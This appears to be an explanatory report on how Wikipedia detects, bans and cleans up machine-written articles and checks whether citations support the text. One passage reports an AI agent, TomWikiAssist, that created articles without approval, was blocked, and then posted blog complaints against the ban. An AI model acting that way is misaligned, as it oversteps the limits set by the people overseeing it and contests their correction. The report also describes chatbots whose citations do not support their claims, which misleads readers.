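Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53% of the experienced readers' explanations. They knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure, such as lists of exactly three items, came up in 36%, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. The readers also noticed writing that was dull or safe, and quotations from different people that all sounded alike. One reader noticed that certain names recurred, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

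Inexperienced readers often drew the wrong conclusions from the same features. They took any fancy word as a sign of a machine and correct grammar as a sign of a human, although people made more grammatical mistakes than machines. Vocabulary also misled experienced readers. They mentioned it in 31% of their explanations for wrongly judging human writing to be machine-written, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve".

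This helps explain why volunteer moderators could recognise ChatGPT's style without software. But the study tested five carefully chosen readers on professionally edited articles, so it doesn't show how well the average heavy user of chatbots would do. The researchers found one excellent reader by chance and then recruited four people with similar backgrounds. The models also date from 2024, and a reader who knows that GPT-4o often used the name Emily may have to learn different patterns for each new model.

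Careful reading is also slow. Readers earned $2 per article, or $15 to $30 an hour, which implies that each spent about four to eight minutes on an article, including the written explanation. A panel of five needed 20 to 40 minutes of combined work. In the earlier invented example, an expert needed 15 minutes to check whether an answer was right. Russell and colleagues considered human review too slow for moderating forums.

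### What authorship leaves open

Even a perfect detector can't show whether an answer is right. If people on a site make mistakes more often than the machine, deleting every machine-written answer makes the site less accurate.

A text's prose and its ideas can come from different sources, and Desai and colleagues asked about each separately. One person may have a chatbot put their own correct answer into English, as a user pointed out during the Stack Exchange dispute, while another rewrites a chatbot's wrong answer in their own words. A perfect detector of machine-written prose would flag the correct answer and miss the wrong one.

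Detecting machine ideas in human prose is harder. In a sample of such texts, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a machine's 98% of the time, but the other leading commercial models did so only 30–80% of the time. Those texts were stories, in which a writer can choose almost anything. A technical question may have only one right answer, and then readers can't tell from the content who thought of it. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, noting that a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whether a person or a model writes it.

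Readers can recognise a machine's style without noticing its mistakes. Russell and colleagues did not study whether the articles were accurate, because accuracy hardly seemed to influence the readers' decisions. The readers could suspect that a quotation was invented because it sounded too much like the rest of the article, but they would have had to look for the source to find out whether anyone had said it.

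## English Wikipedia's rules against machine-written articles

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers five days after the chatbot's release. English Wikipedia's editors didn't adopt a comparable rule until 20 March 2026, more than three years later. Wikipedia's editors debate a proposed rule in public, and it passes only if they reach consensus, which usually takes much more than a bare majority. Administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages and block accounts, don't set policy by themselves.

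Wikipedia's editors could also manage without a rule against machine-written text for longer than Stack Overflow could. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a summary by volunteers who remove such text, says that Wikipedia's existing content policies already covered many of the problems that led other platforms to write new policies. For example, an editor could delete an unsourced paragraph without asking whether a person or a model had written it.

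### Why the early proposals failed

On 6 December 2022, the editor Richard Knipel used ChatGPT to draft an article called "Artwork title". Another editor who tried the chatbot on a different subject thought the overview was decent but found the citations were fabricated.

Editors started drafting a general policy on large language models in 2023. It would have required anyone who added a model's output to check it by hand, including the references, and to disclose which model they had used. Other editors could have removed text that broke these requirements without discussing it first. The proposal combined Server Fault's demand for disclosure with GitHub's demand that posters verify what they post. According to carwilb's *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, the discussion deadlocked and editors kept the text as an essay, which nobody has to follow.

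Most editors wanted some kind of change. Ellia Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby and later proposed the successful rule, explained that editors agreed they needed a rule but found each draft too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). Vucense's *Wikipedia Bans AI* quotes Lebleu as blaming "the standard issues of addressing complex, large-scale issues at once".

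Suppose a proposal contains five requirements, each acceptable to 85% of editors, and that an editor votes against the whole proposal if any one of them is unacceptable. If their objections are independent, only 44% will support it (0.85⁵), while 85% would support a proposal with just one of the requirements. Real objections overlap, so the difference would be smaller, but proposals with fewer requirements would still have an advantage.

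Some editors opposed a strict rule. In 2023 the community considered a ban too harsh, because AI tools made editors more productive, and some experienced editors found them useful for starting drafts. Knipel and another longtime editor, Andrew Lih, worried that Wikipedia was becoming less bold and resisting change by reflex.

In December 2023, while the policy debate was stalled, several editors on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed the same turns of phrase in a number of strange articles. They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find machine-written text and remove it when it broke existing rules. The project had no special powers, but its members learned what machine-written articles looked like and how much work they caused.

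### Deleting unreviewed pages at once

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion, but administrators can immediately delete pages that meet "speedy deletion" criteria, such as pure vandalism and advertising. In August 2025, editors added criterion G15 for pages that a language model had written and no person had properly reviewed.

Reviewers had asked for relief from machine-written drafts. One reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and another complained that invented references took up too much of experienced editors' time. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that Wikipedia had to be able to delete bogus text as quickly as people could generate it.

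Suppose that 50 of these pages arrive every day, and that six editors discuss each page over a week, with each editor spending ten minutes on it. The discussions take 50 hours of volunteers' time a day, and 350 bad pages are online at any moment. If an administrator can recognise an obvious case in three minutes, the same 50 pages take two and a half hours.

G15 covers a page only if nothing but a language model could plausibly have produced it. carwilb quotes three signs: remarks that a chatbot addressed to its user, references that don't exist, and nonsensical citations. 林 (2026) adds in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup, that odd technical markers left by a chatbot can count. Administrators have to rule out innocent causes such as typing errors and dead links, and a single faulty citation isn't enough. The page's creator can press a button to object and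 explain why on the talk page. If an administrator has already deleted the page, the creator can contact them or ask for a review.

These signs also show that the person who posted the page didn't check it. If an article begins "Here is your Wikipedia article on", a model almost certainly wrote it, and the poster almost certainly didn't read it first. Someone who had checked the chatbot's work would have deleted that line and noticed the missing sources. G15 therefore mostly doesn't affect careful users of AI, which probably made it easier to pass than a ban.

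The speedy deletion rule also misses articles by careless users whose chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes. Invented references have become rarer because newer models can search for real sources, though these often don't support the text. An article with real but irrelevant footnotes and no leftover chatbot remarks would normally have to go through the week-long discussion. For this reason, Lebleu called speedy deletion a "band-aid" in August 2025.

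### From one sentence to a ban

On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline whose only rule was that people should not use large language models to generate new articles from scratch. Its full text was two sentences long at the time, and AI Cleanup's summary describes it as "intentionally very spartan".

The guideline didn't define "from scratch", so someone could write a two-sentence article and have a chatbot expand it to 2,000 words, or paste a machine-written section into an existing article. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

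A participant quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that reports to administrators were increasingly about language models and that editors felt overwhelmed. Lebleu then proposed extending the guideline, but was not very confident that the proposal would pass. With two exceptions, the version accepted on 20 March prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite article content, on the ground that the output often violates Wikipedia's core content policies.

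Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. This condition is hard to follow because shortening a sentence can change its claim. Suppose a source supports "the flood may have contributed to the mill's closure". If a model shortens this to "the flood closed the mill", the sentence reads better, but the cited source no longer supports it.

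Editors may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, they need to know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is accurate. They also have to remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources, because even an accurate translation can repeat mistakes in the original.

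The table shows how the three rules apply to some invented cases.

| Contribution | G15 (August 2025) | Guideline of November 2025 | Guideline of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine-written article with a chatbot's remark to the user still in it | deleted at once | prohibited | prohibited |
| New machine-written article whose every source the editor has checked | not covered | prohibited | prohibited |
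| Machine-written section in an existing article | not covered | not covered | prohibited |
| Editor's own paragraph with wording suggested by a model | not covered | not covered | allowed after review |
| Checked translation of a German article | not covered | not covered | allowed |

Reports of the vote differ slightly. Vucense gives 44 in favour and 2 against, while Maiberg, who wrote the 404 Media article on the ban, gives 40 to 2. The totals probably differ because participants leave written comments, and anyone adding them up has to decide how to count late or conditional ones. Adair's figure of more than 40 participants fits both results, and support was about 95% either way.

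### The case against the ban

With only two editors opposed, hardly anyone argued against the ban in the final discussion, but there are serious objections to it.

One objection to a ban is that accurate text does no harm, whoever wrote it. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, took roughly this position in 2025. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* explains that staff did not consider AI use a problem in itself as long as the content was accurate, because other editors could fix the style. A ban removes accurate articles too, but its supporters can defend that as Stack Overflow's moderators did, by pointing to the time it takes to check whether text is accurate.

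False accusations can also harm individual editors. In the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who had edited Wikipedia for 16 years reported being wrongly accused of adding machine-written text to an article they had mostly written. Wikipedia's arbitration committee dismissed their complaint, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, also rejected it. This is one side of a continuing dispute, and it doesn't show how often such accusations are wrong. But someone who wrote an article from memory and books, without saving drafts, would find it hard to prove that they wrote it themselves.

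To limit this risk, the guideline says that style alone is not enough to reject an article or punish its author, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors should check whether the text follows the core content policies and look at the author's other recent edits. An editor who suspects a violation therefore often still has to check the article's sources, as before the ban.

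David Lovett, an editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the rule's spirit but thought it should be stricter. Barkeep49, another influential editor, praised it for restricting language models more than the old guideline did while still recognising that they have uses.

### The list of signs

AI Cleanup's members began by searching for stock phrases. The first articles they noticed in 2023 described places that stood "as a testament" to something or had a "rich cultural heritage". Some ended with a conclusion or a section on why the subject was important, which encyclopedia articles rarely include.

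The volunteers collected such features in Wikipedia's public guide to signs of AI writing, which groups them by type and illustrates them with dated passages from real articles. In one passage, the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 marks "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain".

The guide attributes this style to how language models work. A model chooses likely words, and statements that suit many subjects are more likely than unusual facts about one. It might therefore replace "inventor of the first train-coupling device" with "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander but would fit thousands of people and omits what the person invented.

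The signs of machine writing change as models change. According to the guide, older models such as GPT-4 wrote more blatantly positive text than newer ones. Since 2025, machine-written text has more often listed the newspapers that covered a subject to show that it deserves an article, sometimes in the wording of Wikipedia's own guidelines. It may also attribute a vague opinion to a named critic who never expressed it. Another sign is a mention of someone's "active social media presence", which was uncommon on Wikipedia before about 2024.

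By 2025, AI Cleanup's members were relying more on sentence patterns to spot machine-written text. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée par des humains* (2026), which summarizes an interview Lebleu gave to *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026, mentions two such patterns, grouping things in threes and negative parallelism, as in "not just a bridge but a symbol of hope". Neither is proof alone, because people wrote both long before ChatGPT and models learned them from human writing, but several patterns together are stronger evidence.

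Volunteers also look at an editor's behaviour. Lebleu's example is someone who posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes, which is faster than anyone can type. An honest editor might spend months writing five articles offline and then post them together, but the account's history may show whether this is likely. A new user with five articles on unrelated subjects looks much more suspicious than a beetle specialist with five articles on beetles.

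According to AI Cleanup's guide, volunteers who find a suspicious passage should open its sources and look at what else the same person has recently added. The WikiBlame tool can trace who inserted a particular sentence. Volunteers should talk to the editor first, and ask about AI use if they aren't sure. They can take larger cases to a public noticeboard, where others can examine the evidence.

Since 24 September 2026, the English site has also used a feature called Paste Check, which warns people when they paste longer passages carrying hidden information that shows the text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The user must either remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. 林 points out that the check works only when this information survives the copying, so pasting the text into a plain text editor first would presumably defeat it. The check may still help people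 who don't know about the ban, much like the warning that Stack Exchange promised its moderators in 2023.

### Why a detector score isn't enough

Under Wikipedia's rules, even a very high detector score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion. The guide to signs of machine writing cites detectors' error rates and notes that paraphrasing, formatting and unfamiliar models can cause wrong results. The error rates are a weaker argument now that the best detectors wrongly flag very few English texts, but editors may use any detector, including much worse ones.

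A better reason for the rule is that G15 requires evidence that nobody reviewed the page, and a score can't provide that. A careful editor may have checked every footnote in an article that a model wrote. The March guideline prohibits such articles, but they don't qualify for immediate deletion under G15.

A detector can also flag permitted uses of AI. Pangram flagged most of the research abstracts that were lightly edited with AI in the test described earlier. Wikipedia allows editors to polish their own writing this way, so deleting pages because Pangram flagged them could penalize editors who followed the rules.

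An AI detector's score is also hard to dispute. If an administrator deletes a page because three of its references don't exist, the author can produce the references or admit the mistake, but an author whose page is deleted over a score of 98% can only insist that the score is wrong.

Wiki Education's use of detection avoids most of these problems. It runs its participants' edits through Pangram and automatically emails anyone whose text is flagged. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the organization treats the result as a reason to look more closely at the text, not as proof that a machine wrote it.

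The guide also warns editors against trusting their own judgment too much, but its arithmetic is wrong. It cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90% of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages as machine-written has probably made one mistake. As in the Stack Exchange dispute, the share of wrong tags depends on how common machine-written pages are. If an editor correctly judges 90% of machine-written pages and 90% of human-written ones, 10% of the tags are wrong when half of the pages are machine-written, and 31% are wrong when a fifth are. The five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study would do better, with about 15% of their tags wrong when a fifth of the pages are machine-written.

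### A public list and a secret one

Stack Exchange's moderators kept their list of signs secret so that people couldn't use it to disguise machine-written answers. Wikipedia's list is in a public guide, so anyone can give the list to a chatbot with instructions to avoid everything on it. The guide advises editors not to simply delete the suspicious phrases from an article, since this could make the text harder to detect while leaving its false statements in place.

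The list would be hard to keep secret on Wikipedia, where any editor can revert any other and thousands of people may have a use for the list. On Stack Exchange, moderators decide whether a post breaks the AI rule, so a few hundred people need it.

Wikipedia also risks less than Stack Exchange by publishing the signs of machine writing. Stack Exchange's moderators can delete a post and eventually suspend its author because of the signs themselves. Wikipedia's volunteers mainly use the stylistic signs to decide where to look, and removing them doesn't make a false citation true. But removing them still helps the person who posts the text, because volunteers can't open every source on the site and are less likely to check an article that looks normal.

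Wikipedia's public list of signs of machine writing is better for honest writers who come under suspicion than Stack Exchange's secret list. They can see what made others suspicious and point to articles they wrote in the same style years before ChatGPT's release. Outsiders can also test the public list, which they can't do with the secret one. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a researcher could count how often each sign appears in text from before ChatGPT and drop the signs that were already common.

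### Removing a habitual user's edits

By June 2026, editors had also adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which applies to people who have repeatedly added machine-written text. Other editors can revert such a person's edits without reviewing each one. They can also propose deleting pages to which nobody else has contributed significantly, and an uninvolved administrator deletes those pages after five days if nobody objects.

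The rule applies only if the editor has been blocked for AI use, has become inactive, has admitted using AI and agreed to the cleanup, or is the subject of a noticeboard discussion that reached consensus. A blocked editor must have had time to appeal, usually about a week. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that were very likely machine-written. The rule doesn't normally cover edits made before ChatGPT's release.

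Anyone may restore the removed text if they first review it and its sources and take responsibility for it. This moves the work of checking from the people who remove text to the people who want to keep it. If someone has made 200 such edits, checking them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, while reverting them at 30 seconds each would take less than two. If 60 of those edits were accurate, Wikipedia would lose them too unless someone checked and restored them.

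Like Stack Overflow's moderators in 2022, Wikipedia's editors accept losing some correct text because they don't have time to sort it from the rest. Unlike those moderators, they usually establish a pattern before removing text in bulk, and they explain the removal publicly and leave a way to reverse it.

### The agent that wrote about scalable oversight

In early March 2026, shortly before the ban, an account called TomWikiAssist created several articles and edited other pages. Editors suspected that it belonged to an AI agent, a program in which a language model acts without a person directing each step. They questioned the agent and then blocked it.

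An AI agent named Tom published blog posts complaining about being banned from creating Wikipedia articles. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it had written articles on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and scalable oversight. In one post, Tom objected that its edits cited verifiable sources, but that editors had instead asked whether it was "real enough" to have chosen the subjects.

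The complaint about sources addresses only whether articles are correct, but Wikipedia has long required bots to have approval and human supervision even when their edits are accurate. An early bot, rambot, created short articles on most American towns from census data. Its text followed a fixed pattern, so a reviewer could learn a lot about thousands of articles by checking a few. An agent can make a different mistake in each article, so checking a few may reveal little about the rest.

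Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work 24 hours a day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person, even one who uses a language model. An agent that posted an article every ten minutes would produce 144 a day. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 36 hours.

### German, Ukrainian and Chinese Wikipedia

Each language's Wikipedia makes its own rules. German editors voted for a ban in February 2026, and heise online reports that almost two thirds of the participants supported it. There was far more opposition than in the English discussion a month later. The German rule prohibits articles generated with language models, but people may still use AI for translation, finding errors and research.

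In May, Ukrainian Wikipedia editors adopted a rule much like the English one. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that the rule prohibits generating or rewriting articles with a language model, but allows editors to proofread their own text with one. They may also use one to translate if they know both languages and carefully check the result. They can use AI to search for reliable sources, and whoever adds text is responsible for it.

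Chinese Wikipedia had made less progress in organising its cleanup. Volunteers there created a page for an AI cleanup project on 29 September 2026, but 林 describes it as a placeholder, and a related project was still only a proposal.

### How much new text is machine-written?

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, made an early estimate of how many new articles contained machine-written text. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, and set each tool's cut-off so that it flagged no more than 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. Bayer (2024) reports in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that as many as 5% of the new articles contained significant machine-written text by this measure.

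Brooks and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, because detectors miss some machine-written text. That is probably right, but the 5% also includes some false positives. If *p* is the true share of machine-written articles and *s* is the share of them that the detector catches, then

flagged share = *s* × *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)

when the false positive rate is 1%. With a flagged share of 5% and a detector that catches everything, *p* is about 4%. If the detector catches only 40%, which is what Binoculars managed at a cautious setting in a later test, *p* is about 10%.

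Wiki Education got a similar figure from a different group of articles. It ran Pangram on all 3,078 new articles created through its programmes since 2022, and the tool flagged 178, or 5.8%. Trained students and academics wrote these, so the articles aren't typical of the whole site.

The most recent estimate comes from Lebleu, who worked with the company behind Pangram. According to Le Fil IA's AI-written summary of an interview with Lebleu, Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. It flagged no texts from before ChatGPT, so Lebleu considers the figures a cautious minimum.

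The share of machine-written articles probably rose between August 2024 and late 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable enough to measure the increase. The later figure is four times the earlier one, but the detectors were different and the later figure includes drafts. New users often start with a draft that someone else must approve, and many bad drafts never become articles.

The fall in early 2026 is also hard to interpret. The general ban passed on 20 March, so it can't explain a decline that happened earlier. G15 and the narrow November guideline are more plausible causes, since people might have stopped submitting machine-written articles because editors kept deleting them.

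But Lebleu points out that Pangram might have missed more text from newer models. Suppose 21% of new pages were machine-written in both periods. If Pangram caught 95% of them in late 2025 and 74% in early 2026, the flagged share would still fall from 20% to about 15.5%. Such a drop in the detection rate is quite possible, since the rate differed far more than that between two models in Nakajima and Mizuno's test of Pangram.

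Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the detector on text from each period's most popular models and correcting the estimates for what it missed. They could also compare the English site with Wikipedias that adopted a ban later, such as the Ukrainian one. If the corrected share fell on the English site after March but stayed the same on the Ukrainian site until May, the ban would be a much more likely cause.

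## Checking whether Wikipedia's citations support the text

Wikipedia's editors still have to open cited sources to check that they support the text, despite the ban on machine-written articles. Readers who don't know the subject depend on the same check. It suits them because specialists have already judged the subject matter in the source, so they only have to compare two pieces of text.

A citation check tests whether the cited source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A sentence can pass and still be false, because the source itself can be wrong. When a sentence fails, a non-expert can't tell whether it is false or just has the wrong source.

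### Three kinds of bad citation

The table lists three kinds of bad citation by how long they take to discover. The times are guesses for a source that is free online and in a language the reader knows.

| Problem with the source | How a reader finds out | Time |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't exist | Search for its title or identifier | 1 minute |
| It exists but is about something else | Open it and look for the subject | 3 minutes |
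| It is about the subject but doesn't contain the claim | Read all of it | 15 minutes or much longer |

Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content* describes an article on Leninist historiography citing Russian and Hungarian works that looked legitimate but didn't exist. Volunteers deleted the article. Failing to find a source online doesn't always prove it's fake, because online catalogues leave out some old books and small publishers.

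The article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained machine-written paragraphs that cited real German and French sources. But the sources never mentioned the beetle, and the French one was about another creature, as 林 reports. An editor who checked only that the sources existed would have accepted the footnotes.

An editor who opened the cited sources would have needed German and French, or a translation program. This case is easier than most because a species has the same scientific name in every language. Someone who reads no French can search the text for "Estola" and find nothing, which is strong evidence that the source doesn't support the article. It isn't proof, since zoologists sometimes rename species and a scanned page may not be searchable. Translating the title and a few paragraphs would then show what the source is about. A sentence about the causes of a French rail strike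 would be harder to check because it has no such word to search for.

A citation takes longest to check when the source is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim. A reader can stop after finding a passage that supports the sentence, but has to read the whole source to confirm that there isn't one. The support may also be scattered. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found that when a claim in a biography needed several sentences of a source to support it, those sentences were nearly nine sentences apart on average.

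Sources often support only part of a sentence. In *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a discussion on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, an employee splits a sentence about the band Soundgarden into four claims: the band signed with A&M Records, it did so in 1989, A&M is a major label, and Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign with one. A source could easily confirm all of these except the year. The first 50 sentences the employee examined contained an average of 4.5 such claims each.

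### Wiki Education's review

In the summer of 2025, about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking the 178 new articles from its programmes that Pangram had flagged. They found invented sources, the problem they had expected, in only 7% of the articles, or about 12. More than two thirds, at least 119, failed verification because plausible sentences cited real and relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

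If the staff had checked only whether the sources existed, they would have accepted more than 100 of the articles that failed. Skimming the text wouldn't have helped either, because most of the edits they later reverted had seemed acceptable at first.

A chatbot could produce such citations by writing a sentence from what it learned in training and then searching for a source on the same topic. The sentence might be true and the source good, but the sentence didn't come from that source. This would fit what Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said at a panel in September 2026. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that Ross thinks current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down".

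Newer models also cite real works that don't fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested models on biomedical research questions and used other models to judge the citations. Nearly all the cited works existed, but only 41% of DeepSeek-V4's real citations and 30% of Qwen3.6's fully supported the claims. Nearly half of each model's citations gave partial support. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some support in the full papers.

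Repairing the 178 articles probably took far more time than creating them. Staff moved recent work back to draft pages, cut some articles down to a few sentences and proposed others for deletion. Other editors cancelled several of the deletion proposals, even though staff considered the text in those articles entirely unreliable. Wiki Education concluded that verifying a machine-written article takes longer than researching and writing an article.

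The organisation has since moved much of this work to the people who add the text. According to Wiki Education, when Pangram flags a passage in a live article, staff remove it and ask the author to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it came from. The passage can return if the author does this. This saves the checker time, because they can find the quoted paragraph in seconds by searching the source and then read only that paragraph.

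Pangram has flagged less text since these measures began. Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add machine-written text to live articles in late 2025, but Pangram flagged only 5% of them. The organisation says it can't measure how much Pangram misses, so some participants may have switched to a model or humanizer that Pangram doesn't detect.

### How often people's citations fail

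Wiki Education did not review the articles that Pangram hadn't flagged, so we can't tell from its figures how much worse the flagged ones were. People also cite sources wrongly. The researcher Stephen Turner enters every reference by hand, but in *Agent Skill* (Turner, 2026) he describes citing a 2009 paper by two scientists instead of their 2007 one.

The two-thirds failure rate for articles may sound worse than it is. If an article has 20 citations, each with an independent 5% chance of being bad, it has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad citation. An art history teacher on the panel said that every flagged text in the course had failed verification in some way, but a determined reader could probably find a failure in many long human-written articles too. The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed is much stronger evidence against the machine-written text.

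Estimates of how often Wikipedia's citations normally fail to support the text vary widely. Walden and colleagues divided the sentences of 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into individual claims and used GPT-4o-mini to compare about 100,000 of them with their sources. In the part of the data they analysed, 26.5% of the claims had no support in the cited pages. They left out paywalled and printed sources, which may well support some claims that the web pages don't. They also didn't check whether people or machines wrote the text, but people probably wrote most of what is in established biographies.

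The Foundation employee checked 51 citations by hand, all added by people with fewer than ten edits. About 30% fully supported the text, 25% supported part of it and 25% didn't support it. The rest led to pages in other languages, paywalls or broken sites. This is a poor baseline for human writing, because the edits date from December 2025 and some newcomers may have used a chatbot.

The most favourable estimate comes from the volunteer Alaexis, who found a real accuracy problem in roughly one in 20 to 50 references in *AI Source Verification*. The employee thought this rate was closer to Wikipedia's general rate than the rate in the newcomers' edits was.

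The estimates vary partly because people counted different things. A birth date missing from the cited source counts as an unsupported claim in the biography study, but an editor might not consider it a real problem if another footnote covers it. People also disagree when they judge the same material, and Walden and colleagues agreed only moderately with one another on 160 claims. All of these estimates are still far below the failure rate of an article in which nearly every citation fails.

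### Who opens the source?

In principle, anyone can check a citation on Wikipedia, but the site rarely assigns anyone to do it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, editors made 78,460 edits in December 2025 that used the visual editor to add a citation. If each check took five minutes, checking one citation per edit would take more than 6,500 hours a month, or half an hour a day from about 440 volunteers. That excludes citations added through the site's other editing tool and the millions already on the site.

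A paywall, a foreign language (as with the beetle) or a book that only a distant library owns can stop a reader who is willing to check a citation. These obstacles can make honest work look worse than machine-written text. The art history teacher noticed that chatbots tend to cite free online sources rather than authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. A reader can check a web page cited by a chatbot in minutes, but may never manage to check a careful editor's reference to page 212 of an out-of-print monograph.

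Spot checks take much less time than checking every citation, and they work best on articles with the most bad citations. If nine in ten citations are bad, two random checks will find at least one bad citation 99% of the time. Half an hour per article would therefore have been enough to flag most of the articles in Wiki Education's review. If only 5% are bad, five checks will find one just 23% of the time.

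Wikipedia does assign the job of checking citations when an editor nominates an article for "Good" or "Featured" status, but most articles are never reviewed this way. The reviewer opens a sample of the sources. Anne drew's program (*Veracity*) helps by picking citations from the beginning, middle and end of the article and showing each one beside the text it should support.

Wiki Education is also asking its participants to check citations. In a new exercise, they choose an article containing text by an earlier participant that Pangram flagged, then read the cited source to see whether it contains the information. They also have to check citations when they review each other's work, so each text has at least one reader who has been told to open the sources. This may also discourage some participants from using a chatbot to write.

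404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors have also tried penalties. After AI translations introduced errors into articles, they agreed to block any translator working for the organisation OKA who receives four correct warnings within six months for text that fails verification. This gives the translators a reason to check their work, but someone else still has to open the source before a warning can be given.

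### Software that compares claims with sources

Opening sources takes so long that volunteers have built programs to do it. One, by a volunteer called Alaexis, works on any Wikipedia article. When an editor clicks a footnote, the program takes the text between that footnote and the previous one in the paragraph, or from the start of the paragraph if there isn't one. It downloads the source and asks a language model whether the source supports the text. The editor gets a verdict of supported, partially supported or not supported, with an explanation.

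Each step can go wrong. The selected text may be too short to make sense, or may contain claims that rest on a different footnote. Websites often block automatic downloads. When the Foundation employee examined the program in early 2026, the program cut off sources after 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, so it could miss support further down. A model can also be too strict: one that the employee tested flagged a sentence partly because the source didn't mention that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American.

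The employee estimated that a program couldn't evaluate almost half of new citations. About 10% had no web address or no clear claim, 25% led to sites that blocked the download, and another 10% or so seemed to load but were paywalled or otherwise unreadable.

Alaexis reports that the program catches about 70% of bad citations and wrongly rejects fewer than 15% of good ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 citations, using 15% for wrong rejections. It compares ordinary text, where 3% of citations are bad, with machine-written text, where 60% are bad. The 60% is invented, but Wiki Education found a higher rate in most of its flagged articles.

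| | Ordinary text | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations caught | 21 of 30 | 420 of 600 |
| Good citations wrongly flagged | 146 of 970 | 60 of 400 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 87% | 13% |
| Share of accepted citations that are bad | 1% | 35% |

Most of the program's flags on ordinary text are false alarms, which matches Alaexis's experience. Its flags are usually right when the text is machine-written, so it makes sense to run the program on articles that already look suspicious. But trusting the citations it accepts is riskier in those articles, because more than a third of them are bad. An editor who fixed every flagged citation and then stopped would leave 180 bad ones in the article.

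The explanations may make this worse. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, written explanations did not help programmers catch a model's mistakes, and they may not help Wikipedia editors either. An earlier program, Phlsph7's *Source Verification AI Assistant* (2023), quotes the sentences that are supposed to support the claim, and comes with a warning to editors to use it only with great care. A quotation is safer than an explanation because the editor can compare it with the claim and search for it in the source.

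Checking programs also differ in which citations they flag as bad. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three of them on 300 cited sentences. They mostly agreed on which citations were good, but another program accepted 60–80% of the citations that one flagged. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of an AI search tool, used two programs on 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. Walden and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia might therefore have been much higher or lower with a model other than GPT-4o-mini.

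Models can do badly even at the easiest check, which is whether a source exists. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 50 real and 50 invalid references and let them search the web. They were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best one scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the real references. Searching a library catalogue or a database of article identifiers works better.

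A program that suggests a better source can save editors more work than one that only flags bad citations, since an editor who sees only a flag still has to find out whether the sentence is true. Scientific American describes SIDE, a system that looks for weak citations and searches the web for replacements. When its developers showed the results to Wikipedia users, 21% preferred SIDE's citation, 10% preferred the existing one and 39% had no preference. For the tenth of citations that SIDE rated least likely to support the text, people chose its suggestion 70% of the time, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*.

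These programs have had little influence on Wikipedia so far. Alaexis's program had 14 active users in early 2026. Foundation staff were considering running a similar check automatically on new edits, about 40,000 checks a month, or one a minute. They hadn't decided whether to show the results to newcomers or only to the experienced editors who review changes. Alaexis worried that wrong objections would discourage new editors, and at a false alarm rate like the one in the table, many careful newcomers would get one.

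### Sources that are machine-written themselves

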